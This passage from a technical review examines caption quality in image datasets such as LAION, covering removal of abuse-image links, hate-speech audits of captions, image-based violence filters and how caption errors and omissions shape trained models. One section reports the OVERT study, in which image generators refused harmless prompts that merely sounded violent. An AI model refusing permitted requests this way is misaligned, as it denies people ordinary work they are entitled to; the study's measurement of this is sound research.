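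For the revised version, LAION compared the dataset with about 16 million fingerprints of images and links from child-protection organizations, plus those from Stanford (LAION, 2024). It found and removed 2,236 links this way, without needing the captions or opening any links. LAION regards this number as an upper limit for known material because many of the links were probably dead. Thiel guessed that the true total was two to five times what Stanford had found, but that guess includes images no organization had yet identified. LAION's method also requires an exact copy of the file, so it would miss a known image that someone had cropped or resized.

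LAION used captions again in a further, much broader step, removing pairs whose image scored above 0.95 for sexual content and whose caption matched keywords recommended by child-protection organizations. This removed about 65 million pairs (1.1% of the dataset), or about 29,000 for every link removed by fingerprint. A stricter version of the dataset lowers the threshold to 0.45 to exclude most sexual images and leaves out 176 million pairs.

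| Step | What it relied on | Captions used? |
|---|---|---|
| LAION's original keyword rule | Image tag and words in the caption | Yes |
| LAION's original category rule | Image vectors | No |
| Stanford's choice of samples | Keywords and scores for sexual content | Partly |
| Stanford's identification of images | Fingerprints, image vectors and image classifiers | No |
| Removal of 2,236 links | Fingerprints of images and links | No |
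| Removal of 65 million pairs | Score for sexual content and words in the caption | Yes |

Requiring both a keyword match and a high score spares adult images with unremarkable captions, but it also spares any image of a child whose caption lacks the keywords. In tests by Creţu and colleagues, word lists missed more than half of the pictures of children. These tests used ordinary photos, and people may caption abuse images quite differently, so the results can't be used to determine how many abuse images the keyword step missed.

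## Violent words and the hate-speech audits of LAION

Researchers have checked at least some captions with sexual words and age words against their images, but the largest audit that touches on violent words started from the text alone. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech classifier over captions from two LAION datasets to see whether the larger one had a higher proportion of hateful text. A later version of the study, *Into the LAION's Den*, added a comparison with scores for the images.

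The two datasets were LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. LAION distributes them as 32 and 128 files. The team drew 100,000 captions from each file, which gave 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. For each caption, the classifier returns three scores between 0 and 1:

- "hateful", for whether the text contains hate speech
- "targeted", for whether the hate speech has a specific target
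- "aggressive", for whether the text is also aggressive or violent

The Hate Content Rate (HCR) is the percentage of captions that score above a threshold *t*:

HCR(*t*) = 100 × (captions with a score above *t*) / (all captions in the sample)

The score can be any one of the three or the highest. Using the highest score and a threshold of 0.5, the team found an HCR of 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en, or about 3 captions in 1,000 in each.

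The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.292% to 0.304% for the smaller dataset and from 0.341% to 0.347% for the larger one. Birhane and colleagues report an increase of about 12%, which they calculated from the bottom of the higher interval and the top of the lower one:

(0.341 − 0.304) / 0.304 ≈ 12%

The central estimates give an increase of 15%, so 12% is the cautious figure. The larger dataset has 46 more flagged captions per 100,000. The total number of flagged captions grew far more, from about 1.2 million to about 8 million, mainly because the dataset is more than five times as large.

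The increase appears at every threshold the team tried, and it isn't due to a few unusual files. Rates ranged from 0.26% to 0.33% across the 32 files of LAION-400M and from 0.297% to 0.382% across the 128 files of LAION-2B-en.

### Why the rate rose

Birhane and colleagues suggest two causes. LAION may have taken the additional pairs from worse parts of Common Crawl, and it lowered the threshold of its match filter from 0.3 to 0.28. LAION had written when it released LAION-400M that 0.28 and 0.29 also seemed acceptable in many cases, but that it preferred a conservative value.

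The looser filter could account for the whole increase. Buschek and Thorp found that 16% of the pairs in LAION-5B score within 0.01 of the threshold. If nearly as many fall in the next 0.01, about 30% of the English pairs would have failed the old filter. Those pairs would need an HCR of about 0.45% to raise the average from 0.298% to 0.344%, which is high but not implausible for captions that fit their images less well.

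Anyone with the data could check whether the filter caused the increase, because LAION published a similarity score for every pair. If dropping all pairs that score below 0.3 brought the HCR of LAION-2B-en back down to about 0.3%, the filter would be the likely cause. *Into the LAION's Den* doesn't report this comparison.

### What the classifier measures

The classifier comes from *pysentimiento* (Pérez, Giudici and Luque, 2021), a toolkit for researchers who study opinions on social networks. The classifier's three categories match the labels used in HatEval, a 2019 research competition, so it was probably trained on that competition's data. One of the entries, *UTFPR at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (2019), describes the English training set as 9,000 tweets, each with a yes-or-no label for each of the three categories. Much alt text, by contrast, consists of titles and product names rather than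 one person addressing others.

The two versions of the audit print six captions with their scores. Three of the captions read like titles of adult videos. The table shows one of these and the three other captions.

| Caption | Hateful | Targeted | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline claiming that Biden's spending will go to "Illegal Immigrants" | 0.902 | 0.024 | 0.449 |
| Apparent adult-video title about an "angry blond mistress" | 0.967 | 0.891 | 0.919 |
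| Plea to tell a man to "BURN these pants" | 0.401 | 0.262 | 0.517 |
| Product name of a T-shirt with a joke that begins "shut up" | 0.395 | 0.559 | 0.128 |

All four count toward the HCR, because each has at least one score above 0.5. The headline is hostile to immigrants, and calling it hateful is defensible. The joke about pants is not hate speech by any ordinary definition. The T-shirt caption is commercial, and the classifier apparently scored the slogan as an insult. Six examples are too few to estimate how much of the flagged text comes from shops.

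These scores don't measure what is in the picture. The headline might accompany a photo of Biden or of a border fence, and the image with the video title might show a staged scene or just a face. A high aggression score is therefore no evidence that the image is violent. A low score doesn't rule out a violent image either, since a news caption that soberly describes a bombing contains no hate and should score low.

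The confidence intervals cover only sampling error, and the audit doesn't report the classifier's precision on alt text. This omission matters because hateful captions are rare. Suppose 0.1% of captions are hateful, and the classifier catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.22% of the rest. The HCR would be 0.30%, close to the observed figure, but nearly three-quarters of the flagged captions would be harmless.

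The captions in LAION-2B-en seem to differ from those in LAION-400M, because false alarms at a constant rate would not make one dataset score higher than the other. But the higher score could come from more hate speech, more adult-video titles or more captions for joke T-shirts.

Both versions also give the same rates, 0.298% and 0.344%, for any of the three scores and for "hateful" alone. Either captions like the T-shirt's, which fail only on a score other than "hateful", are extremely rare, or one pair of figures is mislabeled.

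### Text scores against image scores

*Into the LAION's Den* compares the text scores with LAION's NSFW score, which software calculates from the image alone. The correlation was 0.227 for "hateful", 0.215 for "targeted" and 0.076 for "aggressive". Even the strongest correlation explains only about 5% of the variation in the NSFW score.

The team also divided the LAION-2B-en sample at an NSFW score of 0.5, the threshold that LAION recommends:

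| "Hateful" score of the caption | Images scored 0.5 or more for NSFW | All other images |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 91.44% | 99.57% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 2.31% | 0.24% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2.40% | 0.12% |
| Above 0.75 | 3.85% | 0.12% |

Over 91% of the NSFW images have captions with low hate scores, and a filter using only hate scores would keep nearly all of them. But the correlations understate the relationship, because correlations tend to be low when both things are rare. About 6.3% of the captions of NSFW images score above 0.5 for hate, compared with 0.24% of the captions of other images, so such captions are 26 times as common among NSFW images.

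Combined with the overall rate of 0.344%, these figures imply that about 1.7% of the images count as NSFW and that those images have roughly 30% of the hateful captions. A filter based on the image score would leave the other 70% or so in the dataset. An appendix table casts some doubt on this split. It gives 0.501 as the lowest "hateful" score among the NSFW images, which is impossible if 91% of them score 0.25 or less, so the table's columns are probably mislabeled.

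A more basic limitation is that LAION's NSFW score mainly detects nudity and sex, so the comparison could not test whether captions with violent wording accompany violent pictures. The low correlation for "aggressive" is what one would expect from comparing aggression in text with nudity in images.

*Into the LAION's Den* treats the disagreement as a reason to use both kinds of check. When the team looked through examples, it found captions about sexual violence against women attached to inoffensive images. The paper recommends that dataset builders publish raw scores from several text and image detectors and let users choose the thresholds, since a model for illustrating children's stories needs a stricter filter than one for stock photos. The team also acknowledges that it knows of no research on how the classifier performs across varieties of English or on particular topics, and asks others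 to repeat the audit with different classifiers.

This is a reasonable answer to the objection that text scores don't describe images, but it does not make the HCR a measure of violence. If a pair has to pass both detectors, a false alarm from either one is also enough to reject it.

Girrbach and colleagues compared captions with images more directly, searching all the LAION-400M captions they had for 63 words related to crime and looking at who appeared in the matching images. The share of men was 57% larger than in the dataset as a whole. The share of people their software labeled Black was 51% larger, the share labeled Middle Eastern was about three times as large, and the share labeled White was 22% smaller.

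A model could learn these associations even if every caption is accurate. But the count does not show that the captions describe anyone as a criminal, because the person in the picture could be a victim, a police officer, a lawyer or an actor in a crime series. Girrbach and colleagues also did not separate news from commercial text, and news sites probably supply many of these captions.

### Head shots and bath bombs

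Photographers and shops use many violent words in harmless senses. A head shot is a portrait, a photo shoot is a session with a camera, and a bath bomb is a ball of salts that fizzes in water. Shops also sell bomber jackets and bullet journals. These examples are only illustrations, and no published count of such phrases in LAION or a similar dataset seems to exist. There is also little direct evidence on commercial captions and violence.

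Sellers who caption a portrait "head shot" are using the phrase correctly, so this differs from keyword stuffing and is neither over-extension nor omission. A text-to-image model that processes the whole phrase can learn that it means a portrait. A caption-based filter that looks for "shot" can't distinguish this meaning from the violent one, and if it matches substrings, which already caused problems with age words, it would also remove every image captioned "screenshot".

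Suppose 1,000 captions contain "shot", and 50 of them belong to violent images. A word filter would delete all 1,000 pairs, with a precision of 5%, and would still miss violent images whose captions use other words. An image filter that removes 90% of the violent images and no others would leave 955 pairs, of which 5 are violent. The word would stay in the training data, but the share of its captions paired with violent images would fall from 5% to about 0.5%.

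The nearest evidence from LAION itself comes from *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which searched LAION-5B with terms for unsafe content, such as "gun violence" and "knife attacks", and labeled the resulting images by eye. In the violence category, it labeled 268 images safe and 174 unsafe, so even explicitly violent search terms returned more harmless images than harmful ones. LAION's search relies on CLIP rather than the words in the captions, so these figures don't measure the precision of a word filter.

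Companies also check the prompts that users type into image generators, and some of these checks react to single words. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,600 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and tested five systems on 1,800 of them. Four of the five refused a substantial number. FLUX1.1-Pro and DALL-E 3, for example, rejected a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the video game *Minecraft*. Systems that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.898.

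These rates exaggerate how often ordinary users are refused. Existing violence prompts were too mild, so the team had a language model write new ones in deliberately exaggerated language, then kept those that another image model tended to refuse. The study also tested prompts rather than captions. It does show that developers have released systems that confuse violent vocabulary with violent content.

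### Filtering violent images for DALL-E 2

A developer can avoid the ambiguity of words by ignoring the captions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how the company removed images of graphic violence and sex from its training data with filters that looked only at the picture:

1. OpenAI wrote a specification for each category and gathered a few hundred examples that fit it and a few hundred that didn't.
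2. It trained a classifier on these and had people label images that the classifier flagged, most of which were false alarms.
3. To find the kinds of images the classifier missed, it searched the dataset for pictures similar to known misses, and people labeled those too.
4. It ran the finished classifier on the whole dataset, with a threshold that put catching every bad image ahead of keeping every good one.

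OpenAI chose the strict threshold because it is easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of several hundred million images, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's policy.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less graphic and explicit content. But it also produced almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", for which the unfiltered version already produced more men than women.

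OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6%, although the filters had never used the text. OpenAI suspected that the dataset showed women in sexual contexts more often and that the classifiers might also be biased. The figures combine the effects of the two filters, so the violence filter's share is unknown. OpenAI published no counts for words like "shot" or "blood", which would have shown how an image filter changes violent vocabulary. The counting took only a few minutes, so another developer could easily do it.

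As a correction, OpenAI gave more weight in training to images of the kinds the filters had thinned out. A second classifier estimated whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and the weight was:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of four. With these weights, the frequencies of both words were within 1% of their original values. The weights can restore the balance among the kinds of images that survived filtering, but they can't bring back a kind that the filters removed completely.

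For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as hateful imagery. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI did this to get more training data and to reduce the bias against generating women.

The same document reports a test of text as a label for images. OpenAI was building a classifier for racy pictures. At first, it labeled each generated picture by whether a text filter had flagged the prompt, but flagged prompts often produced harmless pictures. When OpenAI corrected the labels with software that analyzes the image, the false positive rate on one test set fell from 16.9% to 9.6%, while the true positive rate hardly changed. On pictures from an early user trial, the true positive rate rose from 83.0% to 89.8%. The experiment used prompts and sexual content, but a violence detector trained on images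 labeled by their captions would have the same problem.

### How well image filters recognize violence

Qu and colleagues also tested several image classifiers on the pictures they had labeled. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and the true positive rate into one number between 0 and 1. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can answer questions about pictures, scored highest on violent images from LAION-5B, at 0.774. Q16, a smaller classifier that LAION had used to look for disturbing images, scored 0.693. Two others scored 0.413 and 0.247, below the roughly 0.56 that flagging every image would have scored. At about $20 per 1,000 images, checking all of LAION-5B with GPT-4V would have cost more than $100 million.

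Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as violent. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tests an existing classifier on an image of a museum firearms display, with a policy that explicitly allows historical and educational displays. The classifier still marks the image as unsafe because a handgun is visible. A word filter makes a similar mistake when it flags "shot" in a caption without considering the context.

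Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, built a larger test of this problem from 265 images and 28 policies. Their labels for violence record whether a weapon is real, whether the violence is fictional, and whether the picture shows a combat sport or comes from the news. The same image can then be acceptable under a policy for journalism and forbidden under one for families. All but three of the images are acceptable under at least one policy and forbidden under another, so a model can't succeed by learning which pictures look dangerous.

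People reached an average F1 score of 90.1 out of 100. The best of the three commercial models tested, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 70.6, and a small model that the team trained for the task reached 76.9. A stricter measure gives credit only if a model changes its answer correctly when the policy changes. On this measure, Gemini's score fell to 50.6 and the team's model's to 72.1. These averages cover seven kinds of content, including nudity and scams, so the scores for violence alone could be higher or lower. Google has since released a newer Gemini model.

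## What caption errors do to trained models

Filtering out violent images doesn't correct errors in the remaining captions. Developers who train on web data have often accepted these errors, on the theory that in a large enough dataset the correct captions will outweigh the wrong ones.

### The case for scale

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known statement of the theory in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*. They trained ALIGN, Google's counterpart to CLIP, on 1.8 billion images with English alt text, and skipped most of the cleaning that Google had done for Conceptual Captions. They still dropped alt text that had fewer than 3 or more than 20 words, appeared with more than ten images, or contained very rare words.

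These rules catch some commercial text. They would remove Google's stuffed puppy caption, which has 28 words, and a list of 40 keywords, but not a ten-word title with two search terms. A rule against rare words cannot catch the most popular search terms because they are common words.

Jia and colleagues trained the same model on several datasets to find out how much extra data would offset the noise. They then had each trained version pick a caption for each of 5,000 photos from MS COCO.

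| Training data | Photos for which the model ranked a correct caption first |
|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions (cleaned), 3 million pairs | 18.9% |
| Raw alt text, 3 million pairs | 8.1% |
| Raw alt text, 6 million pairs | 15.8% |
| Raw alt text, 12 million pairs | 23.8% |
| Raw alt text, 10% of the full dataset | 52.0% |
| Raw alt text, full dataset | 55.4% |

Models trained on the raw text did much worse than models trained on the same number of cleaned captions. They did better with four times as many pairs, and the web has far more raw text than that. The test may even have favored the cleaned captions, because MS COCO captions, like those in Conceptual Captions, describe scenes without naming anyone.

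ALIGN's results are good evidence that scale helps a model on average, but weak evidence about any particular word, since the score would hardly change if the model misunderstood 20 words and got thousands of others right. ALIGN also only matches images with text and does not generate pictures. Jia and colleagues warn that harmful alt text could reinforce harms, and that developers may need to balance the data to avoid reinforcing stereotypes.

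### Where the wrong captions fall

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 correct captions for each of 1,000 words, and someone adds 50,000 wrong captions. For simplicity, each caption counts toward only one word.

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors on 20 words that sell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong captions per affected word | 50 | 2,500 |
| Wrong share of an affected word's captions | 4.8% | 71% |
| Wrong share of all captions | 4.8% | 4.8% |
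| Wrong share, averaged over the 1,000 words | 4.8% | 1.4% |

The overall error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, most captions containing one of the 20 words are wrong. A benchmark that weights every word equally would probably favor the second dataset despite these errors (last row), because its other 980 words have none.

Collecting ten times as much data of the same kind would not help the 20 words. Each would have 10,000 correct captions and 25,000 wrong ones, which is still 71%. What shrinks with more data is the random variation in that share. Its standard error is

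√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the wrong share and *n* the number of captions. It falls from 0.8 percentage points to 0.2, so the model gets a more precise estimate of the wrong mixture.

The effect of wrong captions also depends on how they are spread across different kinds of picture. If a word's 2,500 wrong captions are spread evenly over 100 kinds, each kind gets 25, and the correct kind is still 40 times as common as any other. Guidance would probably suppress most of these wrong kinds, as it did with the scattered "beach" captions. If all 2,500 belong to one kind of picture, that kind outnumbers the correct one by 2.5 to 1.

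Sellers have an incentive to add popular search terms to their captions. Those who look up search volumes will tend to find the same terms, which concentrates the caption errors on those terms. Metaphysic notes that the incentive grew in 2018, when Google removed the button that let people open an image from the search results without visiting its site. The *Far Cry 4* and Ducati captions both added furniture terms, but people picked these two examples for being odd, so they are weak evidence of a wider pattern.

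A good objection is that words that sell also appear in many correct captions. If each of the 20 words had 50,000 correct captions instead of 1,000, the 2,500 wrong ones would again make up only 4.8%. Concentration does damage only when wrong uses of a word outnumber the right ones. For "furniture" they probably don't, since shops post many pictures of actual furniture. "Husband" is more vulnerable, because few people caption their own photos with it and stock contributors may add it to any picture of a couple.

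To know which case is closer to the truth, someone would have to measure three things:

1. For perhaps 100 popular search terms, and 100 equally common words that few people search for, how often does the word fit the picture?
2. When it doesn't fit, what does the picture show?
3. Do the answers differ between shops, stock agencies and other websites?

Checking 400 pictures per word would estimate each share to within about five percentage points. The total would be 80,000 pictures, which would cost $800 at the one cent per picture that Metaphysic used in its estimate. The closest existing figures, from Creţu and colleagues, cover age words, but they pool 211 terms and do not separate commercial captions from others.

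### How often captions and images disagree

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured disagreement between captions and images across whole datasets. They compiled 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 sets of test data, then searched the captions for these concepts and used tagging software to detect them in the images. They counted a pair as misaligned if its caption and image shared none of the concepts.

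| Dataset | Misaligned pairs |
|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 5.3% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 14.3% |
| Conceptual Captions | 16.8% |
| Conceptual 12M | 17.3% |
| YFCC-15M (photos from Flickr with users' text) | 36.5% |

LAION-400M has the lowest mismatch rate, perhaps because of its match filter, but 5.3% is still 22 million pairs. The standard is also lenient, because a caption passes if it shares one concept with the picture. Shutterstock's listing of the couple with cups could pass on the word "cups" alone, even if the man is not a husband. Every extra keyword gives a caption another chance to match, so keyword stuffing could lower the measured rate. The count includes only captions that miss the picture entirely, not those that mix right and wrong words. It also doesn't separate random errors from systematic ones, or single out words for age, sex or violence.

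The study's main result has more to do with omission. Across 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models, performance on a concept followed a logarithmic rule:

performance ≈ *a* + *b* × log(number of matching pairs)

A matching pair is an image and caption that both contain the concept. A model improves as much when the number of matching pairs grows from 1,000 to 10,000 as when it grows from 10,000 to 100,000. If caption writers leave "wheelchair" out of nine in ten captions for wheelchair photos, the number of matching pairs falls tenfold, and by this rule the model loses as much as if nine in ten of those photos were removed.

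That is an inference from a correlation across concepts, as Udandarao and colleagues did not test the effect of removing words from captions. But the pattern held for a CLIP model trained without the 50 million pairs most similar to the test data, and for models trained only on synthetic images and captions. For image generators, the main results are ratings of how attractive the pictures are, and the researchers report similar trends for how well the pictures match the prompt.

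More web data would only partly help, because different datasets tend to lack the same concepts. Across four datasets, the correlation between concept frequencies in any two ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, although their makers had collected and filtered them in very different ways. Over two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in all four. Another crawl would add more pictures of everything, but the words that people usually leave out would still be scarce compared with the rest.

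### Wrong labels that improved a model

*Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence for tolerating errors. The researchers trained more than 50 diffusion models on deliberately corrupted data and found that a few errors improved the images.

Chen and colleagues used two datasets in their main experiments. In ImageNet, which labels each image with one of 1,000 class names instead of a caption, they changed some of the labels to other classes at random. In Conceptual Captions, they swapped the captions of randomly chosen image-caption pairs. They corrupted between 2.5% and 20% of the data and compared the resulting models with models trained on the original versions.

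They judged the generated images mainly by two scores. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much the images differ from real ones as a group, so lower is better. Inception Score is higher when a classifier recognizes each image with confidence and the images are varied. Models trained on data with up to 7.5% errors generally beat models trained on clean data on both scores. For example, 2.5% wrong labels improved the FID of one ImageNet model from 10.12 to 8.98. The images were also more varied, and those from the captioned dataset matched their prompts better. With more errors, almost all the scores eventually got worse, although some stayed better than those of the models trained on clean data.

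When Chen and colleagues further trained the models to follow outlines or other spatial guides, those first trained on slightly corrupted data still produced better pictures.

Their explanation is that a model trained on clean labels can stick too closely to its training images, and a little noise loosens it. They prove this for a simplified case in which each class is a cloud of points with average **μ** and spread **Σ**. With clean labels, the generated points have the same average and spread as the training points. If random noise of strength γ disturbs the labels, the spread becomes:

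**Σ** + [γ² / (1 + γ²)] |**μ**|² **I**

The extra term widens the cloud equally in all directions (**I** is the identity matrix). When the noise is weak enough, this brings the generated points closer to the true distribution by an amount at least proportional to γ²*d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of dimensions and *n* is the number of training examples in the class. The guaranteed gain shrinks as the dataset grows, and could be negligible for a common word in a dataset of billions.

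The proof also depends on the noise having no preferred direction, which commercial errors would have. Suppose a share *q* of the images captioned with a word show something else, and these images have a different average, **μ**′. The average for the word is then:

(1 − *q*)**μ** + *q***μ**′

This moves the whole cloud toward the wrong pictures, however many examples there are.

The experiments had the same limitation. When 7.5% of ImageNet's labels are wrong at random, the errors in each class come from 999 other classes. Each of those typically supplies less than 0.01% of the class's images, so no wrong association is common enough to learn. In the invented example, the overall error rate is the same whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated, but the evenly spread errors (4.8% for each word) fall within the range that improved the models, while the concentrated errors (71%) far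 exceed the 20% at which the experiments stopped.

Two variations were more realistic. In one, Chen and colleagues swapped labels only among the ImageNet classes that also appear in CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset. In the other, GPT-4 rewrote captions to introduce mistakes of varying severity. Slight corruption helped in both, which counts against the idea that only absurd errors are harmless. But the label swaps were still random, and the rewriting did not target words that help images sell. None of the experiments tested words for age, sex or violence.

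FID and Inception Score also don't measure whether a picture shows the requested class, so a model that produced an excellent picture of a cat for the prompt "dog" could do well on both. For the models trained on captions, the team did measure how well pictures matched their prompts, but only as an average over all prompts.

Nor does the improvement require wrong labels. For one ImageNet model, Chen and colleagues compared them with other ways of adding noise during training:

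| Training method | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 9.44 | 138.5 |
| Clean labels with dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting | 8.67 | 145.8 |
| Clean labels with label smoothing, another standard method | 8.49 | 146.3 |
| Some labels permanently wrong | 8.44 | 140.3 |
| Random noise added to the vector of every label | 6.91 | 180.8 |

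Models trained with the permanent errors scored about as well on FID as those trained with the standard methods, but worse on Inception Score. Adding noise to the vectors, as Chen and colleagues recommend, worked far better than any of these. A developer can therefore clean up the captions and still get the benefit of noise by adding it to the vectors.

### Patterns in what captions leave out

Accurate captions can also mislead a model if people consistently leave certain words out. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found this pattern while studying whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender imbalance in its training data, in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*.

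For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 images from LAION whose captions contained the word. They also generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of a/an [occupation] at work". Software estimated the gender of the people in both sets. With *T* as the percentage of women in the training images and *G* as the percentage in the generated ones, they calculated:

amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

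Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but 10% of those in the generated images, an amplification of 15 percentage points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Most of this turned out to come from the choice of captions. The training captions often mention gender, and the prompts did not. When Seshadri and colleagues compared the generated images with captions more like the prompts, the gap shrank:

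| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions containing the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Random captions, also used as the prompts | 0.68 |

Gender words appear in about 60% of the captions, and writers use them more for people who don't fit the stereotype. They mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. If 200 of 1,000 photos of mechanics show women, then at these rates 64 of the women and 560 of the men have captions without a gender word. Women are 20% of all the mechanics but only about 10% of those captioned without a gender word. When a user types "a mechanic", the share of women in the generated images is closer to 10% than 20%.

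This is systematic omission, and the model reproduced it closely. Among engineers whose captions lacked gender words, 10% were women, the same share as in the generated images. The study covers only gender and occupations, so it did not test age, sexual or violent words. Some amplification also remains unexplained. For the prompt "A portrait photo of a/an [occupation]", it was still 8.72 points after both adjustments, and CLIP's text encoder may have contributed its own biases.

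A costume shop's caption for an "adult nun costume" differs a lot from the prompt "a nun", so it may affect the images generated from that prompt less than a simple word count suggests. The extra words in a stuffed caption could likewise limit the damage to results from short prompts. Captions that use a word in a different sense from the prompt may also have less effect than their number suggests. Many LAION captions with the word "president" refer to heads of companies and associations, but Stable Diffusion generated what looked like national leaders, often American ones, for the prompt "A photo of the face of a president".

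However, the captions most similar to the prompts include "Portrait of a smiling teacher in a classroom" and "Portrait of teacher woman working", which read like stock photo titles. Seshadri and colleagues did not check where these captions came from. If many came from stock agencies, the agencies' captioning habits would affect images generated from short prompts more than their share of the dataset suggests. The details that agency writers leave out of titles would then matter most, including ethnicity or a wheelchair mentioned only in the keywords.

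### How well word counts predict the pictures

Sixty-two occupations are a small sample. Girrbach and colleagues compared LAION-400M captions with generated images using a list of more than 2,000 words for social roles and occupations, and aimed for 100 usable pictures per word from each version of Stable Diffusion.

A straight-line fit explained nearly two-thirds of the variation in the share of women, and allowing for a curve added only one to three percentage points. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that indirect associations could account for part of the rest. A word might rarely appear with pictures of women but often appear next to another word that is common in captions for such pictures. The results of Seshadri and colleagues suggest that a difference between the captions and the prompts may also contribute. Girrbach and colleagues counted every caption containing a word, including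 those that mention gender, but their prompts ("A picture of a sailor") did not mention it. Leaving out the captions with gender words might improve the prediction.

These figures measure consistent associations between words and people, whether the captions are right or wrong. A photo of an unmarried man captioned "husband" counts as much as a photo of a married one. If the relationship is causal, sellers who consistently put a word on the wrong pictures would shift the model's output as well as the count, while scattered errors would mostly pull each word's associations toward the dataset average.

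Girrbach and colleagues successfully tested only gender bias in the models. They counted crime words in the captions but did not generate pictures to test for violence, and they did not test age or sexual content. The method may also work less well for adjectives such as "young" or "sexy". In CLIP, the prediction was weaker for a second word list with more general terms, probably because those terms often describe things other than people.

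### Wrong labels and spurious correlations

These results fit fairly well with Nicolas Müller's view, reported by Metaphysic, that spurious correlations, or shortcuts, are a bigger problem than wrong labels. Shortcuts can arise even if every label is right. In Metaphysic's example, people usually photograph dogs from above, so most dog pictures include a lot of floor. A model can then learn to treat the floor as part of what "dog" means.

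The experiments by Chen and colleagues support Müller's doubt that wrong labels do much harm, at least if they are few and random. The models in the studies by Seshadri, Girrbach and their colleagues reproduced consistent patterns in the data, which supports the worry about correlations.

The distinction does not hold when many people make the same mistake. If contributors put "husband" on every picture of a couple, many of the captions are wrong, and together they create a correlation between the word and couples in general. Training cannot treat the errors and the correlation differently. Müller was giving an opinion about mislabeled data in an interview, partly with classifiers in mind, and did not discuss errors that follow search demand.

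The difference affects the remedy. Accurate captions would fix what the model learns for the word "husband", because the pictures themselves are fine. They would not fix the model's association between dogs and the floor under them. That requires photos from other angles, or captions that also describe the floor so that the model can learn to separate it from the dog.

### Adding commercial wording on purpose

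None of these studies inserted commercial wording into captions to see what it does to a model. Chen and colleagues came closest, and their method would need only a small change. One could train four models on the same images:

1. The first gets the original captions.
2. The second gets a wrong word in 5% of its captions, chosen at random from the whole vocabulary.
3. The third gets the same number of wrong words, all from a list of 20 popular search terms, on random images.
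4. The fourth gets the same 20 terms on the kinds of images where sellers would use them, such as "husband" on any couple.

People who don't know which model made a picture would then judge whether it matches the prompt, for both the 20 terms and 20 other words. Comparing the second model with the third would show the effect of concentrating errors on a few words, and comparing the third with the fourth would show the effect of concentrating them on certain pictures.

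Chen and colleagues needed seven and a half days on eight A100 processors to train a model on Conceptual Captions, so training all four models would take about a month on the same hardware. The list of terms could include "girl" and "shot" to cover age and violence. Sexual terms would need more caution because the fourth model would learn to attach them to ordinary photos of people. The researchers would have to exclude every picture of a child before training. If the fourth model still drew the 20 terms as well as the first, the case for scale would look much stronger for commercial captions too.

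## Replacing web captions with machine-written ones

Instead of training on the text that sellers wrote, developers can have a captioner, a model that turns images into text, write a new description of each picture. This practice, called recaptioning, leaves the pictures unchanged. In the formula for concept boundaries, it replaces the web writers' p(*w* | image) with the captioner's. Recaptioning is standard for text-to-image models, according to Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*.

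The procedure has four steps:

1. Developers choose a captioner and often train it further on a small set of good descriptions.
2. The captioner describes every image in the dataset.
3. The developers decide how often the image model will see the new caption and how often the old one.
4. They train the image model on this mixture.

Segalis and colleagues started with PaLI, a Google captioner whose descriptions were accurate but terse. They had people write one short and one detailed caption for each of 100 images, trained PaLI on these, and used it to describe 10 million LAION photos. Then they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on an equal mix of short and long machine captions, with no alt text. As a control, they trained another copy on the same photos with the original alt text.

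| | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | After more training on alt text | After training on machine captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 17.87 | 17.53 | 14.84 |
| Pictures that followed an MS COCO caption | 29.3% | 33.4% | 48.1% |
| Pictures that followed a prompt from DrawBench, a harder test | 15.6% | 13.2% | 22.1% |

Because there was a control group, this is good evidence that the captions caused most of the improvement. Raters also scored the new captions higher for faithfulness and completeness, giving the short ones 3.6 and the long ones 4.3, compared with 2.9 for alt text.

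Some of the gain comes from style, because the machine captions resemble MS COCO captions more than alt text does. Short captions alone produced almost all of the improvement in FID but hardly helped the model draw the requested objects. Long captions did help the model draw them.

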